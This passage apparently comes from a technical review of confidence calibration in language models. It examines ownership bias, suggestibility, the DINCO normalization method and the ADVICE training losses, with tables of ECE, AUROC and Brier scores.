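Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this with MMLU questions and six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. In one version, the answer stood in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it. In the other, it stood in the user's turn, below the question. They then measured confidence with P(True), a percentage, or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were with the answer in the assistant's turn, averaged over the six models:

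| Way of asking | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +15.8 points | +9.8 points |
| Percentage | +18.1 points | +17.9 points |
| Phrase | +26.8 points | +26.1 points |

Every model stated more confidence in the assistant's answer with all three methods, but the gap varied a lot. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. One would expect the opposite from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

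Listing the four options might have affected the results, so they also tested single answers on GSM8K (mathematics), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MMLU questions without options. The average gap in confidence ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points, depending on the questions and the method. But on GSM8K, the gap in stated percentages was less than two points for Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also showed the bias on MMLU, with gaps of 7.6 points for P(True), 11.2 for percentages and 22.2 for phrases.

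### Placement and authorship

The main experiment presented each of the four options in turn as the model's "own" answer. A model would have chosen only one of them, so most of these answers were ones it had never given, and three in four were wrong. The experiment therefore measures the effect of placing an answer in the assistant's turn, which may differ from the effect of having produced it. A slight difference in wording could also account for part of the gap, since the request used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

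Some models can tell that a planted answer isn't theirs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's turn, and the model called it an accident. When they also added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended. A plausible multiple-choice option is probably harder to recognize as planted.

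The supplied-answer test of Kim and Kang comes closer to isolating authorship, because every answer was placed in the assistant's turn and the prompt named no author. On questions that a model had got wrong, its confidence was 4.4 points higher for its own wrong answer than for another model's. This is much less than the 18.1 points for placement, although most of the models and questions were different. Kim and Kang note that even the 4.4 points may not come from authorship, because a model tends to give the answer it would rate as most plausible whoever wrote it. The same explanation could apply to the confident errors that Zhao and colleagues selected, where replacing the model's own answer with anything else lowered confidence.

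Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared the two turns in a different way, by planting an error and checking whether the model still reached the right answer. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 open models without reasoning training. At that average, a model that recovered from 60% of the user's errors would recover from only about 21% of the same errors in its own turn.

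Tsui attributes this blind spot to training data in which assistants rarely correct themselves. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, and reasoning models had little or none. This suggests that a model may fail to question its own turn out of habit, without rating the contents more highly. Tsui claims only that conversational role matters, because the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote a text from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

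The effect was also much smaller for errors the models had made themselves. When Tsui presented these errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving a model's real answer into the user's turn may therefore help less than experiments with planted answers suggest.

### What the user-turn remedy changes

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a remedy based on their finding, which is to put the model's answer in the user's message when asking how confident the model is. This requires no training, labelled examples or access to the model's parameters.

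The remedy clearly lowers confidence, but it is less clear that it makes confidence more informative. Only one option in four is right, so confidence should average 25% across all the options. The models' average was far higher, so almost anything that lowered it would have improved ECE. When the models stated confidence as percentages or phrases, ECE fell by nearly as many points as confidence did.

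The paper reports no AUROC, but its Brier scores offer a clue. If confidence is too high by g on average, and one subtracts the same amount d from every rating, the Brier score improves by

2dg − d²

For Qwen3 30B, average confidence fell by 0.354 when the answer moved to the user's turn. Its ECE had been 0.676, which equals g if the model was overconfident at every level. The formula then gives an improvement of 0.353, compared with an actual improvement of 0.354. Averaged over all six models, the formula gives an improvement of about 0.19 for percentages and 0.085 for P(True), compared with actual improvements of 0.195 and 0.088. Moving the answer therefore helped about as much as subtracting a fixed number of points for each model would have.

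The phrases improved by 0.25, more than the 0.19 this calculation predicts, so they probably became more informative. Most of the extra gain came from the two Qwen3 models. But their Brier scores of about 0.06 look surprisingly good, since the paper generally reports no clear separation between right and wrong options.

Rating every option at 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. With the remedy, the average score was 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so only the phrases did better than this uninformative policy, and only slightly.

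Lowering a model's confidence can also make it underconfident. When Qwen3 4B rated answers in the user's turn, its P(True) fell by 16.4 points but its ECE improved by only 0.2, so underconfidence must have replaced much of the overconfidence. This risk is greater in ordinary use, where a model rates the answer it chose, because that answer is right far more often than one time in four.

A model can show both ownership bias and answer-independence. For example, a model that stated 90% confidence in any answer in its own turn and 70% in any answer in the user's turn would have a large ownership bias and complete answer-independence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested for ownership bias by changing the apparent source of the same answer, while Seo and colleagues tested for answer-independence by changing the answer and keeping its source the same.

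Some results suggest an interaction between an option's content and the turn it appears in. For one group of wrong options, the models' confidence was close to zero in the user's turn but as high as 60% in the assistant's. The models must have taken the content of those options into account to reject them in the user's turn, and placing them in the assistant's turn weakened that rejection.

### Instruction tuning and the chat format

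Ownership bias explains only part of the overconfidence of chat models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared each model's base version, which has only learned to predict text, with its instruction-tuned version, which they tested with and without the chat template. They took the probabilities of the letters A to D as the model's confidence. Instruction tuning raised average ECE from 6.2 to 19.3 points, and the chat template added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose slightly at each step. Without the template there is no assistant's turn, so ownership can hardly explain the first, much larger increase.

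Models differed widely around the average. ECE rose by 32 points for Gemma 3 4B but by only 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well models sort requests by purpose, and found that instruction tuning worsened calibration in five pairs of models and improved it in three. Qwen2.5-3B's ECE, for example, fell from 0.220 to 0.085.

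Tuning can even improve the calibration of stated confidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of three models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. In all nine comparisons, tuning raised stated confidence and worsened the calibration of the answer probabilities, but in six it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence.

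Base models often stated too little confidence, so raising it could improve calibration. On grade-school science questions, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B got 82.2% right but stated only 49.2% confidence. After tuning, its accuracy was the same but its stated confidence was 90.4%, which reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 33.0 to 8.5 points. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had selected. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models rate all four options, and in those tests the same rise in confidence would have made calibration worse.

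The harm to answer probabilities may come from preference training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained only to imitate example replies were better calibrated than a third version, which had also been trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This fits the evidence that reward models give confident replies higher scores, although this kind of preference training doesn't use a separate reward model.

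### Attachment to a first choice

A model may also become more confident simply because it can see its earlier choice. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*, but the figures here are from the preprint.

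Researchers asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded the probability of each option. In a second request, they repeated the question and either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". They also included advice from a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The model then chose again. This test is impossible with people, who would remember their first answer even if the researchers hid it.

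When Gemma 3 12B received blank advice, its average confidence in its first answer stayed almost exactly at the original level if the answer was hidden, but rose 21 points if the answer was visible. The model also changed its mind less often when the answer was visible, in 13.1% of cases instead of 32.5%. The rise in confidence was similar for Gemma 3 27B (20 points) and somewhat smaller for GPT-4o (14 points).

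The same models overreacted to disagreement. Suppose that a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

That is a drop of 17 points. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B reacted to disagreement 2.58 times as strongly as Bayes' rule prescribes, which in this example would lower its confidence to about 37%. It reacted to agreement only about 10% too strongly. *Not One Belief* reports a similar asymmetry for P(True), which hardly moved when a user agreed or asked again but changed when the user contradicted the model.

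When Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two numbers was even and displayed the wrong one as the model's first answer, the model switched in 74.5% of cases. So, at least when the question was trivial, the model compared the displayed answer with the question and didn't merely copy the answer.

The effect also seems to depend on whose answer it is. When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, it changed that answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). They describe changes only to the wording of the second request, so the answer presumably stayed in the assistant's turn. If so, the difference came from the label rather than the placement. But the new request also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is itself a reason to trust the answer less.

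*Who Flips?* (2026) showed seven models arguments against their answers. The models switched answers more often when told that they had produced the arguments themselves. The increase averaged 7.1 points, but it was less than one point for two of the models.

Kumaran and colleagues measured the probability of choosing an option, not stated confidence, which is the main limitation of their experiment for answer-independence. Seeing an answer could make the model more likely to choose it again without changing the percentage it would state. Still, the experiment shows how an answer can raise confidence without adding information, which would explain why some models become more overconfident after they answer.

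### Suggestibility and rival answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute overconfidence to suggestibility, a model's readiness to accept a claim because it is in the prompt. A model's trust in its own answers cannot easily explain this overconfidence, because their prompts already present a "candidate answer" in the user's message without naming an author. Moving an answer to the user's turn would therefore not remove the overconfidence.

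Their remedy, Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO), compares confidence in an answer with confidence in its rivals:

1. The model gives an answer and generates several alternatives, called distractors.
2. It rates each of them in a separate request.
3. A second, small model judges which statements imply or contradict one another. Distractors that duplicate each other or don't contradict the main answer count for less.
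4. One divides the confidence in the main answer by the weighted total, unless the total is below 1.
5. One averages the result with the share of sampled answers that agree with the main answer.

If f is the model's confidence, a₀ its main answer and w the weight of each distractor a, the fourth step is

normalized confidence = f(a₀) / max(1, f(a₀) + Σₐ w(a) f(a))

If a model gives Nevada 95%, California 80% and Oregon 50%, the ratings add up to 225%, and dividing by that total lowers its confidence in Nevada to 42%. GPT-4.1's ratings for the question about the Mufti of Tunisia added up to 960%, so each rating of 100% would become about 10%.

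The full method did well for both Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, with about ten requests per question:

| Measure | Qwen3-8B, ECE | Qwen3-8B, AUROC | GPT-4.1, ECE | GPT-4.1, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| P(True), normalized | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

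Sampling more answers could not replace the distractors, since even 100 samples from Qwen3-8B gave worse calibration than DINCO. The two parts also complement each other, because the answer that Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate was the one it rated highest on only 592 of 1,000 questions.

Normalization is also an indirect test of answer-independence. If a model gave every answer the same confidence, dividing by the total would cancel that confidence out. An answer with nine equally rated alternatives would get 10% on every question, and the result could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Normalization instead made P(True) better at separating them, so P(True) probably does differ between answers. But the weights also contribute information. Without them, the AUROC of normalized P(True) for Qwen3-8B was 0.778, lower than before normalization.

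The result was weaker for stated percentages. After normalization, their AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.607 for GPT-4.1 and 0.595 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The distractors came from a different procedure, so the comparison with P(True) isn't exact, but the weaker result fits the other evidence that stated numbers contain less information about the answer than token probabilities do.

Ownership and suggestibility can both inflate confidence in the same answer, and the totals that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report give a rough idea of how much each might matter. When models stated confidence as percentages, their confidence in a question's four options added up to 315% when the options were in the assistant's turn and 243% when they were in the user's. Moving the answers to the user's turn removed about a third of the excess over 100%. With P(True), the total fell from 198% to 135%, which removed almost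 two thirds of the excess.

Suggestibility could explain what remains, but so could a high default confidence that doesn't depend on the answer. Unlike suggestibility, a fixed default should give roughly the same total for familiar and unfamiliar topics.

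## How does ADVICE train a model to base its confidence on the answer?

Seo and colleagues' method, Answer-Dependent Verbalized Confidence Estimation (ADVICE), shows a model a right and a wrong answer to the same question and trains it to state high confidence in the right one and low confidence in the wrong one. This changes the model itself, whereas moving an answer into the user's turn or dividing its score by the scores of competing answers changes only the resulting confidence score.

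### From 4,000 questions to about 1,000 pairs

The questions come from TriviaQA, and the model supplies the wrong answers itself:

1. Sample 4,000 questions from the TriviaQA training set.
2. Have the model answer each one by always choosing the most likely next token, and keep only the questions it gets right.
3. Have it answer those questions again with random sampling, and pick one of its wrong answers at random.
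4. Store the question, the right answer and the wrong answer as a triplet, in one version that asks for a letter grade and another that asks for a digit.

The question about Mike Tyson's boxing license became this triplet:

(Which state renewed Mike Tyson's boxing license in 1998?, Nevada, California)

In other triplets, the wrong answer is the shift key instead of the space bar as the largest key on a keyboard, or Victoria instead of Waterloo as the London station with the most platforms. It matters that these mistakes are plausible, because the models Kim and Kang tested could already reject absurd answers without training.

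About 1,000 training examples remained for Gemma-2-9b-it, 1,000 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 2,000 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The second step alone cannot have removed so many questions, because Gemma answers about 71% of TriviaQA questions correctly, so about 2,800 of its 4,000 should have passed. Many questions were probably dropped because the third step produced no wrong answer, which every pair needs. Mistral's results fit this explanation. It was 30.5 points overconfident on TriviaQA, so it can't have answered more than about 65% of the questions correctly, yet it kept the most examples. If this explanation is right, the training questions are mostly ones that the model can answer but sometimes gets wrong.

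### The four losses

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. ADVICE uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so with the rank of 16 that Seo and colleagues chose, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs about 131,000 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. They applied these corrections to the attention components of every layer and went through the data four times.

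For each triplet, P_right is the probability distribution over the confidence scores the model could state after the right answer, and P_wrong is the distribution after the wrong answer. Their means, μ_right and μ_wrong, are the model's expected confidence in each case. For example, if a model writes 9 (which counts as 1) with probability 70% and 6 (which counts as 0.667) with probability 30%, its expected confidence is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.667 = 0.9.

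The language-modelling loss preserves the model's ability to answer questions. It is low when the model gives high probability to each of the T tokens in the right answer:

L_LM = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(xₜ | earlier text)

It does not include the wrong answer, so it gives the model no reason to write "California" more often.

The divergence loss makes the two confidence distributions differ:

L_JSD = max(0, 0.6 − JSD(P_right, P_wrong))

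The divergence cannot exceed 0.693, so a target of 0.6 is demanding. On a scale with only "high" and "low", the model could meet it by saying "high" with 98% probability after Nevada and "low" with 98% probability after California. Seo and colleagues found that ECE on TriviaQA fell as they raised the target. But the model could also meet the target with the labels wrongly swapped, "low" for Nevada and "high" for California, or, on a numeric scale, by moving all its probability from a 9 to an 8.

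The margin loss therefore sets the direction, and the sum loss makes the two expected confidences add up to 1:

L_Margin = max(0, 1 − (μ_right − μ_wrong))

L_Sum = |1 − (μ_right + μ_wrong)|

The total loss is the sum of all four, with equal weights. The table shows the margin and sum losses for some invented confidences:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Margin loss | Sum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
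| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that states confidences of 0.8 and 0.2 already satisfies the sum loss, but its margin loss is still 0.4. The margin loss reaches zero only at 1 and 0, the only two numbers on the scale that differ by 1. With letter grades, which cover only 0.1 to 0.9, it never falls below 0.2. Seo and colleagues set the target gap at 1 because that was larger than any gap they observed, so the margin loss never reached zero.

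### How the margin and sum losses work together

With equal weights, the margin and sum losses combine into a simple expression:

L_Margin + L_Sum = 2 × max(μ_wrong, 1 − μ_right)

The margin and sum losses add up to twice the confidence in the wrong answer or twice the shortfall from full confidence in the right one, whichever is larger. For an overconfident model, the confidence in the wrong answer is nearly always larger. If confidence is 0.9 in the right answer and 0.7 in the wrong one, the combined loss is 1.4. Raising confidence in the right answer to 1 leaves the combined loss at 1.4, because the margin loss falls by 0.1 and the sum loss rises by 0.1. Lowering confidence in the wrong answer to 0.6 reduces it to 1.2. These two losses therefore begin by reducing an overconfident model's confidence in wrong answers, although the divergence loss may also change its confidence in right ones.

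The sum loss can also reduce overconfidence directly, even if the model does not learn to base its confidence on its answer. If a model gives both answers the same confidence, the margin loss is 1 whatever that confidence is. The sum loss, however, is 0.84 at the untrained models' default of about 92%, and zero at 50%. Since exactly half the answers in the pairs are right, 50% is also the correct average confidence for the training data. The sum loss is twice the net calibration error within each pair.

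Whether two confidences should add up to 1 depends on the question. Nevada and California are not the only possible answers, since the model also produced Oregon and Connecticut. A model that gave Nevada 60% and each of the other three 10% would be coherent, but its total for Nevada and California would be 70%, and the sum loss would be 0.3. Wang and Stengel-Eskin normalize only totals above 1, but the sum loss penalizes totals below 1 just as much. The problem would be worse on questions the model knows nothing about, where both answers may deserve a confidence near zero. The second step of the data construction removes most such questions from training, so the constraint does less harm than it would on a broader set.

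### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a stated probability a score once the outcome is known. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, define a rule as proper if the expected loss is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence c, the expected loss is

p × (loss at c if right) + (1 − p) × (loss at c if wrong)

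The rule is strictly proper if c = p is the only value that minimizes the expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives an example in which the true probability is 0.7, and stating 0.9 or 0.5 gives a worse expected score than stating 0.7.

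The absolute error, |c − outcome|, looks similar to the Brier score but is not proper. For a true probability of 0.7, the expected losses are:

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the absolute error, the best policy is to state 100% for anything more likely than not and 0% for anything less likely. This bears on ADVICE because, with its target at 1, the margin loss is the absolute error added up over the two answers:

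1 − (μ_right − μ_wrong) = (1 − μ_right) + (μ_wrong − 0)

Suppose a model can identify the right one of the two answers only 70% of the time. Calibrated confidences would be 0.7 for the likelier answer and 0.3 for the other, giving an expected margin loss of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.84. If the model states 1 and 0 instead, the expected loss falls to 0.3 × 2 = 0.60. The other losses don't correct this exaggeration. The sum loss is zero either way, the divergence loss is lower when the separation is larger, and the language-modelling loss doesn't involve confidence.

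Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* about a reward based on the absolute gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. They note that this reward is not a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't necessarily give a model an incentive to be calibrated.

In practice, training stops long before a model reaches the minimum of the loss. Seo and colleagues never observed a gap as large as 1, so their models did not end up stating only 100% and 0%. Good calibration therefore depends partly on how far training has gone, as well as on what the loss rewards.

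A smaller margin would exaggerate less. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a margin loss on confidence. The paper argues that labels of 1 and 0 are poor targets for borderline answers, and that a margin loss has the advantage of avoiding them because it only requires better reasoning to get more confidence than worse reasoning. ADVICE loses that advantage by setting the margin to the full length of the scale. With a margin of 0.4, for instance, the honest confidences of 0.7 and 0.3 would give a loss of zero whenever the model had the order right, though even this loss would not be a proper scoring rule.

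Softer targets are another option. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target halfway between its label and the question's success rate. If a model correctly answers Nevada three times out of four and otherwise answers California, the targets are 87.5% for Nevada and 37.5% for California. Averaged over the model's answers, the targets equal its 75% success rate, so the best confidence for the question as a whole stays the same under a strictly proper rule. These targets are less noisy, but they introduce some bias in the confidence for a particular answer.

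A proper rule doesn't guarantee calibration either. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events with five different strictly proper rules as the reward, keeping the data, number of training steps and other settings the same. On 965 new questions, ECE ranged from 0.043 with the logarithmic score to 0.095 with a rule that puts most of its weight on probabilities near 50%, compared with 0.110 before this training. Each rule had only one training run, so some of the spread may be due to chance. Even so, one has to measure calibration after training with any of these losses, and there is less theoretical reason to expect it with ADVICE.

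### Half right by design

Half the answers in the training pairs are right, but in use the share depends on the questions, and the correct confidence changes with it. Suppose that 60% of the answers of a certain kind in the pairs are right, and the model learns to state 60% confidence in such answers. If the model is right nine times out of ten on an easier test, the odds that an answer is right start nine times higher, so the same evidence from the answer should lead to a confidence of about 93%. On a test where only 40% of its answers are right, the same evidence should lead to 50%. This could explain why Gemma became underconfident on the easy SciQ questions after training. Wang and colleagues also balance their training data, though across confidence levels, and acknowledge that this departs from the model's actual mix of answers. They therefore checked calibration with and without the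 balancing.

The exclusion of questions that the model gets wrong may be the more serious limitation. In every training pair, the model prefers the right answer and produces the wrong one only some of the time. It could therefore reduce the loss by learning to recognize its preferred answer, without learning anything about correctness. On new questions, the model normally gives its preferred answer, so it would state high confidence even when that answer is wrong.

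A graded version of the rule would work better. If the model learned to state higher confidence the more strongly it prefers an answer, its confidence would probably track correctness to some extent, since average token probabilities do. But it would still fail on errors that the model makes consistently. One could test this by adding pairs in which the model prefers the wrong answer and the right one comes from the reference data.

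### Using the answer and recognizing a correct one

Training on pairs has one clear advantage over training on single answers. With single answers to different questions, a model can reduce its loss by learning which questions are hard, without using its answer. In ADVICE, both answers in a pair are to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't help to separate them. The model has to use the answer to reduce the margin loss below 1 or the divergence loss below 0.6.

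But the pairs are also labelled, and the margin loss uses the labels to teach the model which answers deserve high confidence. Wang and colleagues therefore list ADVICE among the methods that set their confidence targets by whether the model's own answers are correct. A model can use its answer without recognizing whether it is correct, as in the cases that Zhao and colleagues selected. If ADVICE improves discrimination, the improvement could come from the model attending to an answer it previously ignored, from training on about a thousand labelled examples of right and wrong answers, or from both.

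An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the pairs but choosing at random, once for each question, which answer to label as right. The model would still have to distinguish the two answers to reduce its loss on the training pairs, but it could no longer learn anything about correctness from the labels. If answer-independence were the main obstacle, some of the gain in discrimination on new questions might remain. If the gain disappeared entirely, that would suggest the correct labels are necessary, although training on random labels could also make the model use its existing information about correctness badly. A second comparison would keep the correct labels but train on one answer at a time, roughly as ConfTuner does with a version of the Brier score.

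## Does ADVICE improve calibration and discrimination?

Seo and colleagues trained three small models with ADVICE: Gemma-2-9b-it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They tested them on TriviaQA, the source of the training pairs, and on MMLU and LogiQA, which were not used in training. ECE fell and AUROC rose in all nine combinations of model and question set. The AUROC gains were large on TriviaQA and small on LogiQA, and it is harder to tell whether they come from the models' use of their answers.

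### Results on three question sets

Each cell of the table gives ECE in percentage points, then AUROC in percent. "Default" is the untrained model with a plain request for confidence, and "prompting" adds an instruction to consider the answer. ConfTuner, Li and colleagues' method, trains confidence on one answer at a time.

| Model | Questions | Default | Prompting | ConfTuner | ADVICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
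| Gemma | TriviaQA | 21.9 / 52.7 | 21.4 / 53.9 | 5.7 / 82.7 | 6.2 / 77.4 |
| Gemma | MMLU | 21.0 / 50.1 | 21.0 / 50.4 | 11.0 / 75.7 | 5.6 / 65.9 |
| Gemma | LogiQA | 39.1 / 50.9 | 39.0 / 50.3 | 18.4 / 71.4 | 11.9 / 57.8 |
| Llama | TriviaQA | 16.9 / 56.2 | 12.1 / 59.7 | 5.2 / 66.3 | 10.4 / 77.0 |
| Llama | MMLU | 26.9 / 50.8 | 25.5 / 52.8 | 13.9 / 58.2 | 8.6 / 69.2 |
| Llama | LogiQA | 53.8 / 50.5 | 48.1 / 50.4 | 28.6 / 54.4 | 23.0 / 57.9 |
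| Mistral | TriviaQA | 32.8 / 51.6 | 27.6 / 52.8 | 8.1 / 80.3 | 14.5 / 74.7 |
| Mistral | MMLU | 35.3 / 51.5 | 36.3 / 49.9 | 36.0 / 70.8 | 28.7 / 62.7 |
| Mistral | LogiQA | 51.8 / 52.1 | 49.2 / 51.4 | 24.8 / 63.1 | 35.6 / 59.3 |

Telling the model to consider its answer did little to improve calibration. Gemma's ECE fell by half a point at most. The largest drop for any model was 5.7 points, for Llama on LogiQA, which still left an ECE of 48.1.

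ADVICE raised AUROC by 21 to 25 points on TriviaQA, by 11 to 18 on MMLU and by about 7 on LogiQA, where AUROC stayed below 60% for all three models. So what the models learned from trivia carried over to other questions, but the gains shrank as the questions became less like trivia.

The ADVICE figures are averages over two confidence formats (letters and digits) and three training runs. For Gemma on TriviaQA, ECE averaged 6.2 with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, while AUROC varied by only 0.5. A developer who repeated the training could expect about the same ranking of answers, but overall confidence might be several points higher or lower.

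### Better than always stating the average?

A model that always states its own accuracy has a Brier score of a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy, and an AUROC of 50%. This makes a useful yardstick, because a model that scores worse would do better to state one fixed number. Seo and colleagues report accuracy after training for Gemma and Llama, so one can calculate it for six of the nine combinations:

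| Model | Questions | Brier, default | Brier, ADVICE | Brier, always stating the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | TriviaQA | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.203 |
| Gemma | MMLU | 0.247 | 0.186 | 0.198 |
| Gemma | LogiQA | 0.404 | 0.258 | 0.249 |
| Llama | TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.148 | 0.173 |
| Llama | MMLU | 0.297 | 0.207 | 0.220 |
| Llama | LogiQA | 0.529 | 0.301 | 0.243 |

ADVICE is clearly better than the fixed number on TriviaQA and slightly better on MMLU. On LogiQA it is worse for both models, although its Brier score is much better than the default's. Nearly all of that improvement came from lowering the default confidence of about 92%, which was far too high for models that got 39% and 53% of the puzzles right. The comparison puts ADVICE at a slight disadvantage, since nobody knows the accuracy on a new test in advance.

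### New formats and unchanged accuracy

Training used only letters and digits, but calibration also improved in other formats. With percentages and decimals, ECE on TriviaQA fell from between 19 and 28 points to between 5 and 7 for both Gemma and Llama. On MMLU it fell from between 25 and 33 points to between 9 and 15. The paper gives no AUROC for these formats. However, the Brier scores on TriviaQA, at 0.140 to 0.164, are better than a model could achieve by stating the same confidence for every question, so some of the discrimination must have carried over.

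The comparison is less reliable when the models state their confidence as "low", "medium" or "high". The paper counts "high" as 0.9, so untrained Gemma, which gets about 72% of MMLU right, can be at most 18 points overconfident, but the paper reports a net error of 25.5 points. All six figures for untrained Llama with words are also identical to those for untrained Gemma with percentages, which looks like a copying error. The trained models' figures, with ECEs of 7 to 12 points, don't have these problems.

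Training did not make the models worse at answering. Gemma's accuracy changed by no more than a point on any of the three datasets. Llama's rose by 2.6 to 2.9 points on TriviaQA and LogiQA. Seo and colleagues call this rise negligible, but it matters a little because a model that answers more questions correctly becomes less overconfident even if its confidence stays the same. When they trained Llama only to write the right answers, with none of the losses that act on confidence, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 16.9 to 13.3, so 13.3 is the fairer baseline for judging those losses.

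### The comparison with ConfTuner

Seo and colleagues write in their preprint that ADVICE beat ConfTuner in 19 of 24 comparisons outside the training set (two question sets, three models and four measures), but their results table shows only 16 wins. Adding the cases where ADVICE lost but a combination of ADVICE and ConfTuner won brings the total to 19, which may explain the discrepancy.

Half of the 16 wins come from Llama, where ADVICE and ConfTuner were trained on different questions. ADVICE was trained on TriviaQA. The ConfTuner model was one that Li and colleagues had already published and had trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. The choice of training questions can make a big difference. When Li and colleagues trained ConfTuner on GSM8K's mathematics problems instead of HotpotQA, its AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 68.2% to 59.8%. ADVICE's lead over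 ConfTuner on TriviaQA is 10.7 points, so the training data could account for much of it.

Seo and colleagues retrained ConfTuner on their own data for Gemma and Mistral. With these two models, ADVICE did better than ConfTuner in 8 of the 16 comparisons outside the training set, but in none of those that measured AUROC. When TriviaQA is included, ConfTuner had the higher AUROC in all six combinations of model and question set, by 3.8 to 13.6 points, while ADVICE had the lower ECE in three of the six.

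Even this comparison is flawed, because the two methods used different prompts. In ADVICE, the model is prompted for only a few keywords or an option letter. ConfTuner's prompt includes three worked examples and has the model write one or two sentences, then a final answer, then a digit, so the model has more text on which to base its confidence. Half of ADVICE's results also come from a scale of only five letters, which produces more ties and tends to pull AUROC towards 50%. But ConfTuner's style of prompt seems to do little without training. Li and colleagues used a similar prompt on untrained models and measured an AUROC of 60% for Llama and 51% for Ministral-8B on TriviaQA.

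The difference in prompts also affects the claim that ADVICE offers the best balance of calibration and token use. ADVICE generated the fewest tokens, but a model that has to write a sentence will use more tokens than one that writes a keyword, whatever its training.

Seo and colleagues also trained models with the ADVICE and ConfTuner losses together. They call the benefits "orthogonal", meaning that each method corrects something the other misses. For Gemma and Mistral, this holds for calibration but hardly for discrimination. Compared with ConfTuner alone, the combination lowered ECE in five of six cases but also lowered AUROC in five of six. Compared with ADVICE alone, it raised AUROC on the LogiQA logic puzzles from 57.8% to 69.0% for Gemma and from 59.3% to 68.0% for Mistral. The models must therefore have had more information about their LogiQA answers than ADVICE had taught them to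 report.

This result weakens the case for the theory behind ADVICE. ConfTuner only rewards confidence that matches whether the answer is right, and has no loss that pushes the confidences in two answers apart. Yet it separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as ADVICE did. ConfTuner may also make confidence depend on the answer as a by-product, but Seo and colleagues did not report testing it for that.

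### Underconfidence on easy questions

On SciQ, the set of science questions that Gemma and Llama answer with over 90% accuracy, ADVICE made both models' calibration worse and their discrimination much better:

| Model | Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Default | 4.9 | 0.052 | 50.3% |
| Gemma | Self-consistency | 4.0 | 0.063 | 70.3% |
| Gemma | ConfTuner | 6.8 | 0.069 | 77.2% |
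| Gemma | ADVICE | 14.2 | 0.074 | 72.6% |
| Llama | Default | 3.7 | 0.082 | 52.0% |
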